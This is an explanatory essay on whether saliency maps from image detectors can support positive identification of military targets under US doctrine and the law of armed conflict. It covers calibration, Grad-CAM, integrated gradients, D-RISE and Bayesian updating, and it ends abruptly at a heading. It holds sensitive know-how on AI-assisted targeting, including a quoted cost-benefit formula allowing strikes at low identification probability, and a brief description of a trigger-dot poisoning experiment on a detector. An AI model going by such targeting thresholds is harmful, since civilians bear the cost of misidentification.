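# Saliency Maps as Evidence Toward Positive Identification of a Military Target

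## What positive identification demands in doctrine and law

A saliency map is an image overlay that scores each region of a picture by how much it supposedly contributed to an image-recognition model's output. Software normally shows the scores as colour, so the highest-scoring regions stand out. Positive identification, or PID, is the determination an attacker must make before firing that the object in the sights is what the attacker believes it to be and is a lawful target. Whether a saliency map may count as evidence toward PID depends partly on how reliable the map is and partly on what military doctrine and the law of armed conflict require of evidence. No public source shows armed forces using saliency maps in live engagements.

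Suppose a drone is watching a road outside a town. Its video goes to a detector, a model that finds objects in sensor imagery and gives each one a box, a class label and a confidence score. The detector draws a box around a truck and labels it a military vehicle. The operator opens a saliency map, which shows a coloured patch (the highlight) over the truck's cargo bed.

### One truck, four questions

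An operator who asks whether a truck is a target is asking four questions: is something there, what class of object is it, which individual object is it, and is it lawful to attack? The label "military vehicle" makes these questions easy to confuse because it can be mistaken for a judgment about lawfulness, when at most it identifies the object's class.

If the box encloses a solid object and not a shadow or a heap of rubble, the operator knows that something is there, but it could still be a farm lorry, a burnt-out bus or a plywood decoy. If it is a real truck of a type the enemy army drives, it may still not be the truck that took on rockets at a depot at dawn. Armies sell off old trucks and other people steal them, so it could be an identical one that a building firm bought at auction. Even if the drone has followed the truck from the depot without a break, so that its identity is certain,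 the crew may have unloaded on the way. The army may also have handed the truck to its medical service, in which case the law forbids the attack even though the operator has identified the right class and the right individual truck.

An attacker who sees an enemy tank in the middle of a battle does not need to know which tank it is. An attack on a civilian-type truck, however, is often lawful only if the attacker knows which truck it is, because whatever makes it a target (what it loaded, where it went, whom it met) is specific to that truck. Identification from this kind of behaviour is a separate subject.

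US doctrine also separates some of these steps. *JP 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, treats a target's characteristics as the basis for detecting, locating, identifying and classifying it. These are four separate tasks, and none of them establishes that the target is lawful.

### Two American usages of "positive identification"

The official US joint definition of PID specifies a method, the "observation and analysis of target characteristics". It lists visual recognition, electronic support systems, non-cooperative target recognition, identification friend or foe, and "other physics-based identification techniques" as means. Electronic support systems pick up and analyse an object's own emissions, such as its radar. Non-cooperative target recognition works out an aircraft's type from features of its sensor signature, without the aircraft's help. Identification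 friend or foe sends a coded radio query that friendly transponders answer.

That list comes from air defence and makes most sense there. The definition is from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, on countering air and missile threats, which the Joint Chiefs reissued on 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. Trucks carry no friend-or-foe transponder, and most emit nothing that would distinguish a military truck from a civilian one. Air-defence doctrine also has a separate term, procedural identification, for conclusions drawn from behaviour such as location and trajectory.

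The two settings differ in their rules as well as their sensors. Around key installations, commanders can declare a "weapons free zone", in which air-defence crews may fire at any target "not positively recognized as friendly". Failure to identify an aircraft there counts against it, whereas under the treaty rules below, failure to identify the truck counts in its favour.

Combat identification, a related term, has the same origins. It means characterising detected objects accurately enough "to support an engagement decision", and the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* divides it into three levels: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, what type of platform it is, and what it intends. The second level is the class question, and whether an attack is lawful depends partly on the other two. But the scheme applies only to objects already detected, and it has no level for individual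 identity or legal status. These omissions matter little in air combat, because an enemy fighter is a military objective by its nature, so allegiance and type very nearly settle whether attacking it is lawful. They matter more for an unmarked truck, whose driver may be loyal to the enemy state and still be a civilian delivering bread.

Ground forces use the phrase differently. When the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began, the US military adopted positive identification (PID) to help soldiers apply the legal principle of distinction. Pocket cards summarising the rules of engagement (the directives on when and against whom troops may use force) defined PID as "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target" (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019). *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, their study of how much doubt the law tolerates before an attack, traces similar language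 back to the 1990–91 Gulf War, when attack procedures forbade pilots to release a weapon at a target they could not positively identify.

The joint definition specifies the means of identification but not the level of confidence, and the pocket-card definition does the reverse. An analyst who recognises an army-pattern truck from its heat signature has made a positive identification in the first sense, but may be far from reasonably certain that the truck is a legitimate target. A soldier who watches men fire a mortar from the back of a pickup has that certainty, whatever the make of the pickup. Anyone who claims that a sensor or a display "contributes to PID" should say which sense they mean. The pocket-card sense, used on the ground, is the one that bears on the law and matters for the truck.

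Schmitt and Schauss dislike the phrase "positive identification" (PID). They argue that "positive" suggests a fixed threshold, while the legal standard varies with the circumstances, and that commanders often write PID into rules of engagement for policy reasons that go beyond what the law requires. They conclude that its wide use does not prove that states accept any particular level of certainty as a legal duty.

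### What Additional Protocol I requires

The legal rules come mainly from Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds 174 states. The United States is not a party, but it accepts most of the targeting provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The Protocol starts from the principle of distinction, which requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives.

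Article 52(2) sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An army truck in service meets the first condition by its nature. A civilian truck can meet it by use if it is hauling shells, or by purpose if the enemy is going to make it haul them. Schmitt and Schauss call the second condition often neglected. Their example is a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross one day, when nobody can say that its loss would hamper the enemy at all.

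Few of these criteria are visible in a single frame of video. An object's nature sometimes is, and so in a sense is its location, though the location's military meaning comes from a map and a plan. Use is visible only if the cargo or the activity is, and purpose concerns the future. Schmitt and Schauss raise a case very close to the drone operator's when they ask how sure an attacker using infrared sensors or night-vision goggles can be that the image shows a military vehicle and not a civilian one. Their question concerns only the vehicle's nature. The highlight on the cargo bed may lead the operator to think that the identification also reflects the bed's contents, and so the truck's use.

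The definition also applies "in the circumstances ruling at the time", which Just Security, an American forum on national security law, reads as requiring a contemporaneous assessment of the object's status. It was discussing a strike on 28 February 2026 that hit a school in Minab, Iran, at about the same time as the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility next door. The school had once been part of that facility. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) set out the applicable law while the Pentagon was investigating, when outdated intelligence was already suspected. If that suspicion is right, the attackers identified the correct building but relied on old information about its use, which better imagery of its walls would not have corrected.

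Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt whether a person is a civilian". Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as places of worship, houses and schools. If it is doubtful whether such an object is helping the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Trucks are not among the listed examples, and an army-pattern truck would not normally count as dedicated to civilian purposes. Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can also bar attacks on other objects, especially those that would qualify as military objectives only through use or purpose. A plain commercial truck fits that description.

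The presumption of civilian status has weaker support among experts for objects than for people. The AMW Manual, on air and missile warfare, which a group of experts drew up at Harvard, applies the presumption to persons and not specifically to objects, although reasonable doubt can still stop an attack on an object that civilians normally use. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, records agreement on the presumption for persons but no consensus on objects. NATO's targeting doctrine, by contrast, recognises the presumption only for objects. The status of the people in the truck's cab must be determined separately from that of the truck. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the hostilities.

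Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible ..." that the objectives are military objectives within the meaning of Article 52(2), that they are not civilians or civilian objects, and that they have no special protection. The clause on special protection covers the medical truck. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* points out that the duty has no fixed checklist, because each strike calls for its own measures. Commanders who strike from a distance depend on information from intelligence services and reconnaissance, and they remain responsible for judging how reliable it is.

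None of these articles gives a number or level of certainty. The best-known interpretation comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 judgment in the trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges held that nobody may attack a person "when it is not reasonable to believe" that the person is a combatant, given the attacker's circumstances and available information. The test is objective, so an honest but unreasonable belief fails it, though a reasonable belief can pass even if it is wrong. The test applies to the belief as a whole, so a piece of evidence such as a highlight matters only if it affects whether that belief is reasonable.

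### The presumption of civilian status in the US manual

The 2015 edition of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, the department's official legal guidance, stated that customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status for persons or objects. Michael Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman criticized that passage as clearly mistaken in 2016, but the department did not change it until it published an update on 31 July 2023. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* lists the two main changes, a rewritten section 5.4.3 on assessing information and a new section 5.5.3 on feasible precautions to verify targets.

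Under the 2023 revision of the DoD manual, commanders must presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Schmitt, who quotes the new text in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), welcomes the change and sees it as bringing the manual into line with what American forces were already doing. A commander who has no information about a person must treat that person as a civilian, and one who has some information weighs it in good faith. The same applies to a house, a school or a place of worship.

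Under the update, a commander may attack despite "some doubt" after acting in good faith on the available information, taking feasible precautions to verify the target, and meeting the other duties to reduce harm to civilians. The Department of Defense stressed in its announcement that the law does not stop commanders from deciding "at the speed of relevance", even in high-intensity conflict.

Reactions were mixed. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in the same Articles of War series, called the presumption a misnomer. Schmitt concedes that attackers ask themselves whether they are striking lawful targets, not whether they have rebutted a presumption, and that the legalistic word might make troops too cautious. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, judged the changes significant but thought they created confusion about how to carry them out. Lawfare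 contrasts the manual's emphasis on good faith with the view of Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Netherlands and France that the law requires accurate intelligence before an attack, including on where protected objects are. The difference matters for a drone operator, who can trust a display in good faith when it is wrong.

The 2023 text still appears to be in force, since no later revision has surfaced and legal commentary on the Minab strike in 2026 cites section 5.4.3.2 as current. The institutions around it have changed more. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) credits US forces with improving their targeting in earlier years by relying on multiple intelligence sources, using teams that advised on the civilian environment, and confirming that a target was a lawful military objective before approving a strike. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement*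 (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since abolished those teams and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. With fewer people assigned to ask about civilians, applying the presumption depends more on the person looking at the screen.

### How certain is certain enough

Armed forces and courts have used several phrases for the confidence an attacker needs. Some describe how sure the attacker must be, while others describe how much doubt is enough to stop the attack.

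| Wording | Where it comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable certainty" | US rules-of-engagement cards, Iraq | Sets the confidence a soldier needs before engaging |
| "Near certainty" | US policy of 2013 for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields | Sets the confidence needed about the target, and also that no non-combatant will come to harm |
| "Substantial doubt" | UK Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict | Gives the person the benefit of the doubt only once doubt is this large |
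| Doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back | AMW Manual | Bars the attack, judged by someone in the same circumstances |

"Near certainty" is a policy standard, which a government can adopt or drop without changing the law. Under the British wording, the commander must first assess information "from all sources" available at the time, but the rule of doubt does not override the duty to protect the commander's own troops.

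Schmitt and Schauss think it a mistake to look for the right point on a scale at all. The certainty an attacker needs varies, they argue, with what is at stake: the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the law will put up with. They find support in the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose guidance ties the standard of doubt to the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake would do to either side. They write their view as an inequality:

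VDE · PDE > VUH · PUH

VDE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and PDE is the probability of getting it. VUH is the weight of the harm if the target turns out to be a civilian or a civilian object, and PUH is the probability of that harm. PDE equals the probability that the identification is right, times the probability that the weapon does the intended damage, times the degree to which that damage would produce the effect. PUH equals the probability that the identification is wrong, times the probability of damage.

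The weapon is about as likely to destroy the truck whoever owns it, so that factor cancels from the inequality. Let p be the probability that the identification is right, A the military advantage (already discounted for how far destroying the truck would help) and H the harm of hitting a civilian truck. The attack passes if p is greater than H / (H + A). If H equals A, p must exceed 0.5. If H is four times A, p must exceed 0.8, and if A is four times H, p must exceed 0.2.

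In that last result, the attacker fires at a probability just over 0.2 that the truck is military, despite thinking it is probably civilian. Schmitt and Schauss insist that nobody should apply their formula mechanically, and they accept that an attack may not rest on mere speculation, but they also write that a valuable enough target may merit attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification". Firing at such low probabilities is hard to reconcile with the Galić test, since nobody reasonably believes what they think is probably false. In a later Articles of War post, Schmitt writes of an affirmative obligation to conclude that the target is a military objective, and an attacker at 0.2 has not reached that conclusion.

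The legal philosopher Adil Haque, as summarised by Schmitt and Schauss, sets a minimum standard of evidence for every target. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be strong enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises as the target's military value falls. Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque imports moral philosophy into the law. That may be true, but the Galić judges also required a reasonable belief, and Haque's account fits their test better than Schmitt and Schauss's does. The two accounts agree on most practical cases but differ when a supposed high-value target has more likely than not been misidentified.

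Geoffrey Corn's proposal, also in their survey, borrows tiers from American search-and-seizure law. Attacking military personnel and equipment would require only reasonable suspicion. Attacking objects that civilians normally use would require probable cause, and attacking civilians who may be taking a direct part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the evidence. For strikes on unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities, Corn would ask for something like clear and convincing proof. The tier that applies to the drone operator's truck depends on its class, which the detector reported. If the operator accepts a mistaken label of "military vehicle", the label both serves as evidence and lowers the amount of evidence the operator thinks necessary.

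Circumstances can also have the opposite effect. The US manual lists the time and resources reasonably available among the factors in whether a judgment was reasonable, along with the risks to civilians and friendly forces and the expected advantage. If the truck is speeding toward a checkpoint, the soldiers there may have only seconds and a single camera. If it is parked outside a warehouse and the drone has three hours of fuel left, the same box, label and patch of colour justify much less, because the operator can keep watching.

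## How a detector's output becomes a highlighted region

### From pixels to a box and a score

The detector receives a frame of the drone's video as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel if the camera is thermal and three if it records colour. In a convolutional neural network, the older of the two common designs, small filters slide across that grid. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and corners, and later layers combine those responses into patterns such as a wheel or a windscreen. The grids usually shrink along the way, so a cell in the last layer covers a sizeable block of the original picture. The network learns these patterns in training, which adjusts the filters until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples.

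The detector computes many candidate boxes from its last feature maps. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes each candidate as a vector with three parts: the corners of the box, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box holds an object of any kind), and a probability for every class on the detector's list. Some detectors leave out the objectness score. Software then drops the candidates that score below a threshold and, where several boxes cover the same object, keeps the highest-scoring one. The operator sees the remaining boxes, such as one around the truck with the label "military vehicle" and the number 0.91.

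### Why 0.91 is not a 91% chance

The last step of the network converts its raw class scores into numbers between 0 and 1, which makes them look like probabilities. The scores are calibrated if, for example, about 91 of every 100 detections scored 0.91 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a much newer 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This happens partly because, once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce its error measure by raising its confidence.

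Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by one constant fitted to held-out images. It worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets, but it relies on the detector being used on images that resemble the held-out ones. That condition fails when a detector trained on one country's roads is used in another country.

Detectors are harder to calibrate than models that label a whole image. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that researchers have found neural-network detectors miscalibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The error can also depend on a box's position and size, so *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes a test that groups detections by these as well as by score. Recalibrating the scores does not necessarily fix a detector's other errors.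 *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration made the confidence scores better calibrated, but the fog still degraded the placement of the boxes.

Someone also has to set the threshold below which no box appears. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) proves that the cheapest threshold at a given distance is the lowest score at which

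P(correct) / P(false alarm) ≥ cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

Schmitt and Schauss's inequality can be used to set the display threshold before the operator has looked at anything. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the screen should show only detections that are at least 80% likely to be correct. The score that meets this standard may vary with distance. If a score of 0.6 is right 80% of the time at one kilometre, but a score of 0.85 is needed for the same accuracy at four kilometres, a single threshold will be wrong for at least one of those distances. An empty screen also needs careful interpretation because, as *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out, detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied.

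Calibration also cannot add a class that is missing from the list. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a ship classifier trained on the 20 most numerous classes in the Jane's Fighting Ships database. Given a photograph of a whaling ship, it returned 28% for "training ship" and 20% for "patrol boat". Similarly, the truck's score of 0.91 measures how well the picture matches the training examples labeled "military vehicle", and a good plywood decoy may match them very well. A poster from the Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office (2022) proposed showing a "competency measure" that would adjust the confidence for how well the machine's training covered the task.

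### Grad-CAM, with a worked example

A saliency map takes one of the detector's numbers and spreads the credit for it over the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, do this with the last convolutional feature maps, on the reasoning that these combine the most meaningful patterns with some remaining sense of place. The name is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. A gradient here is the amount by which the class score y would rise for a small rise in one cell of a feature map. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all Z cells of each map Aₖ to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero:

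wₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

S(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose the truck fills the frame and the last layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. Map 1 responds to ribbed canvas and map 2 to glossy panels, which in the training images mostly belonged to civilian lorries. The raw score for "military vehicle" is y.

| | Top left: cargo bed | Top right: cab | Bottom left: rear wheels | Bottom right: front wheels |
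|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 value | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Map 1 gradient | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Map 2 value | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Map 2 gradient | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Grad-CAM value | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gradients of map 1 average 0.5 and those of map 2 average −0.25. For the cargo bed the sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2, and for the cab it is 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 4 = −1. The cab counts against the label, but the method sets negative sums to zero, so the operator sees a bright patch on the bed, a faint one on the rear wheels and nothing on the cab. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because such pixels probably belong to other classes, and they found that without this step, maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. This makes sense for finding a cat in a photograph, but an operator deciding whether a truck is military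 would want to know that the cab was evidence against the label.

Grad-CAM takes little compute, since it needs one forward run of the network and part of one backward run, but it suits detectors poorly. In YOLOv3, a widely used detector, one feature map holds many detections at once, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted all the objects of a similar category instead of the one in the chosen box. In a convoy of two trucks, the map for the first truck could highlight both.

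### Integrated gradients

Gradients have a weakness of their own, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a one-variable function. Let the score rise with x until x reaches 1 and stay flat at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient map gives x no credit, although x produced the whole score. Integrated gradients start instead from a baseline x′ that stands for "no input", usually a black image, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image x:

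IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5, and x receives a credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the score. In general, the credits of all the pixels add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations are usually enough to get within 5% of the exact total.

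The first factor in the formula is zero for any pixel with the same value as the baseline, so that pixel gets no credit, however the network used it. A black baseline therefore can never highlight the black parts of a truck, which are its coldest parts on thermal imagery that displays heat as white.

### Random masking for detectors

The third method, D-RISE, needs no access to the inside of the network. It extends a technique for classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA paid for part of the work. It covers up random parts of the image, runs the detector again, and checks whether the original detection survives. The steps are:

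1. Generate N random masks. Each starts as a coarse grid, 16 × 16 in most of the published experiments, whose cells are open or closed with equal probability. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges and shifts it by a random amount.
2. Run the detector on every masked copy of the image.
3. Compare each box that comes back with the original detection. The similarity is the product of the boxes' overlap, the agreement between their class probabilities, and the new box's objectness score.
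4. Keep the best similarity for each mask as that mask's weight wᵢ.
5. Add up the weighted masks: H = Σ wᵢ · Mᵢ.

If the best box on a masked copy has an overlap of 0.8 with the original box, a class agreement of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5, that mask gets a weight of 0.36, the product of the three. A low value in any of them therefore lowers the weight. Regions that were visible in the copies whose masks got high weights end up with high totals.

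On a standard set of everyday photographs, the brightest point of the D-RISE map fell inside the object's box 97% of the time, against 52% for Grad-CAM applied to the same detector. This test measures only whether the map lands on the object, so a map could pass while misrepresenting what the model relied on. D-RISE is also slow. With 5,000 masks on an Nvidia Tesla V100 chip, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for a slower detector. A truck doing 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly a kilometre in 70 seconds. Newer chips are faster, but the method still has to run the detector once per mask for every frame.

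D-RISE can also explain boxes that the detector never produced. In one example, the detector missed a backpack, and the researchers supplied the box themselves and obtained a map centred on the straps. This is useful for finding out why a detector fails, but a highlight around a hand-drawn box on an operator's screen does not show that the detector found anything there.

### What changes for transformers

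Newer vision models are often transformers, which cut the image into square patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. They have no last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM has to be adapted, typically by arranging the patches back into a grid. Integrated gradients and random masking carry over almost unchanged. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB, for example, used RISE, a random-masking method, on their transformer ship classifier. Displaying the attention weights themselves as a map can mislead, because information also reaches the output by other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this warning about an older kind of network, and transformers have such routes too.

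### Display choices that alter the picture

Every method leaves settings open, and each of them can move the highlight while the model and its score stay exactly the same.

In the worked example, Grad-CAM gave each feature map one averaged weight. If the software multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead, the cargo bed gets 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the rear wheels get 1.0 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6, so the bright patch moves from the bed to the wheels. An operator who took the first picture as a hint about cargo would take the second as a hint about the chassis. Real methods also differ in how they weight cells. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) combines weights per cell with weights per map, because Grad-CAM's highlights on radar images were incomplete and lost detail.

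Integrated gradients requires the user to choose a baseline image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares several on the same images and the same network. A blurred copy of the image avoids a single-colour baseline's blindness to its own colour, but favours sharp edges and fine texture over smooth surfaces. Random noise has a milder version of the blindness, because some noise pixels match the image, and averaging over many noise baselines smooths this out. The smoother map looks more authoritative, even though the image and the network are the same.

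The last step, assigning colours, matters a good deal. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots absolute values, so a pixel that lowered the score looks as bright as one that raised it by the same amount. In a figure of a diseased retina, Sundararajan and colleagues used green for positive credit and red for negative, and the insides of the lesions were negative. Software may also cap the top 1% of values so that a few extreme pixels do not wash out the rest. For their localisation tests, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum. That cut-off would keep the rear wheels in the example, which are at 25% of the maximum, while a 50% cut-off would leave only the cargo bed. Software commonly scales the colours to each map's own maximum, which makes the hottest region red even when the score behind it is low.

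### Targets a few pixels wide

Grad-CAM produces a 14 × 14 map on the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested. The networks' input images are 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The software interpolates between the centres of the cells to fill the whole image, which makes the map look smooth and precise.

Suppose the truck is 10 pixels long and 4 high, which is generous for a distant vehicle. It fits inside one cell. If only that cell is hot, interpolation spreads the colour over a square 32 pixels wide, and the truck fills 40 of its 1,024 pixels, or 4%. The patch is centred on the cell wherever the truck is within it, and is too coarse to separate the cargo bed from the cab, or the truck from the ditch beside it. The masks in D-RISE are also coarse. On a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel frame, a 16 × 16 grid has cells 120 pixels wide and about 67 high. Petsiuk and colleagues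 also used a 30 × 30 grid, which needs more masks and leaves more speckles.

Integrated gradients give each pixel its own value, but 40 pixels contain little to explain. Zooming the camera helps because it puts more pixels on the truck, whereas enlarging the recorded image adds no detail. In wide-area motion imagery, where one airborne sensor films several square kilometres, objects are so small that methods find them mainly by movement. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB write that only very coarse guesses about class are possible there, based mostly on estimated size. A highlight on the cargo bed therefore requires a close or zoomed-in view.

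### The question a saliency map answers

A saliency map shows which parts of an image moved a given score, as measured by a given method. In the D-RISE map of the truck, a red cargo bed means that the detector tended to return the same box and label when the bed stayed visible. The map contains no information about rockets under the canvas, because the detector had no class for rockets and therefore no rocket score to explain.

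A saliency map shows only what affected a detector's score, but an experiment by Petsiuk and colleagues shows how useful that can be. They trained YOLOv3 on images in which they had put a coloured dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box. Afterwards, a dot on plain background could make the detector report a hydrant, and the D-RISE map pointed to the dot. The map correctly located what had affected the score, although no hydrant was there.

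A map can therefore be drawn for a wrong label too. In the whaling-ship example, the software drew one heatmap for the military label and another for the civilian label. The harpoon had raised the military score, and the rigging had raised the civilian score. Both maps could accurately describe the model without settling what the ship is. Sundararajan and colleagues add that when a map looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the model or the mapping method is at fault.

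### What fielded and prototype displays show

The best-documented American system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to surveillance imagery. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* recounts how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with technology companies through a series of exercises. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how its computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite or drone video, with yellow boxes on the user's screen marking where the detections are. No public document shows Maven, or any other fielded targeting system, adding a saliency map to these boxes.

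*Enhancing Trust in AI-Powered Situational Awareness Systems for US Army Ground Vehicles*, a set of slides from the contractor Strategic Ai Services, describes an object-detection system installed in an Army-funded vehicle simulator. According to the slides, the detector's proposed boxes already explain a little, but they don't show which features within a box mattered. To find those features, the company proposes a faster form of occlusion that it can apply inside a single box. Occlusion covers regions of an image and measures the drop in the detector's confidence.

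A white paper by Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB shows a fuller display for a submarine's periscope camera, though only as a schematic and not a product. Boxes on the screen show each object's distance, class and confidence score. When the classifier cannot decide between military and civilian, a warning appears, and the officer clicks on it to see a heatmap for each label. In the paper's scenario, the officer sees that the military score came mainly from the bow, zooms in and recognises a whaling harpoon. The heatmap showed the officer where to look, but the officer made the identification by eye from a sharper picture. The white paper says the photograph was chosen specifically for the demonstration.

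Radar images make that last step much harder. Synthetic aperture radar computes a picture from echoes collected at different angles, and the result can be noisy, blurred and geometrically distorted. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) says that only a trained and experienced eye can tell targets apart in such images. Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAHD*, built a prototype for this case with funding from the Army Research Laboratory. It shows the commander the radar image with the most influential pixels in red, along with the probabilities of the most likely classes. It classified targets correctly 99.2% of the time on a standard collection of ten vehicle types.

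When the prototype classified a vehicle correctly, the red pixels lay mainly on the vehicle and its radar shadow, but when it was wrong they were often scattered over the background. It mistook a BTR-70 troop carrier for a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, scoring the wrong label 46% and the correct one 39%, and a T-72 tank for a BRDM-2 scout car, at 27% to 25%. Wijeratne and colleagues advise commanders not to depend solely on the classifier when it has misclassified something, but a commander at the screen has no way of knowing when that has happened. A usable warning would have to come from the scatter of red pixels, and the researchers do not report how often correct classifications show the same scatter.

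## How much a highlight adds to the evidence about a target

A highlight, like any other observation, is evidence that a truck is military only if it appears more often with military trucks than with other trucks. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often it appears.

### Updating by likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability of seeing it if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) sets out the rule for using the ratio, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

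posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.25. The prior odds are those the observer holds before the observation, and the posterior odds are those the observer should hold after it. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. On this view probabilities are personal, so two people with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

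Military identification already uses this rule, mostly for aircraft and ships. Ralston's *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, tabulates how often each source gives each reading for friendly and for hostile aircraft. In the paper's made-up figures, a visual observer reports "hostile" for 50% of hostile aircraft and 10% of friendly ones, a ratio of 5. The observer fails to identify 40% of each kind, so a failure to identify has a ratio of 1 and carries no information. Failure to answer a friend-or-foe query is evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because 90% of hostile aircraft but only 40% of friendly ones fail to answer.

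*Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes the standard process that naval, air-defence and reconnaissance systems use. Software converts each source's report into a set of likelihoods, multiplies the sets together, and then applies a prior called the Force Mix Ratio, which expresses how common each kind of object is expected to be in the area. Bodenmüller, who works for Airbus, extends the process to more sources, including automatic target recognition, the military term for software like the detector monitoring the road.

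The same rule applies to the truck. All figures in the truck example from here on are invented. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 trucks on the road are military, so the prior is 0.20. The detector fires on 90% of military trucks and 5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 18. A detection raises the odds that a truck is military from 0.25 to 4.5, and the probability from 0.20 to 0.82. Counting trucks gives the same answer. The detector fires on 180 military trucks and 40 others, so 82% of the 220 trucks it flags are military.

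Unlike the 0.91 next to the box, this 0.82 also depends on what share of the trucks on the road are military. If only 20 of the 1,000 trucks were military, the same detector would draw a box around 18 of them and 49 of the others, so a boxed truck would have a 27% chance of being military.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from the map

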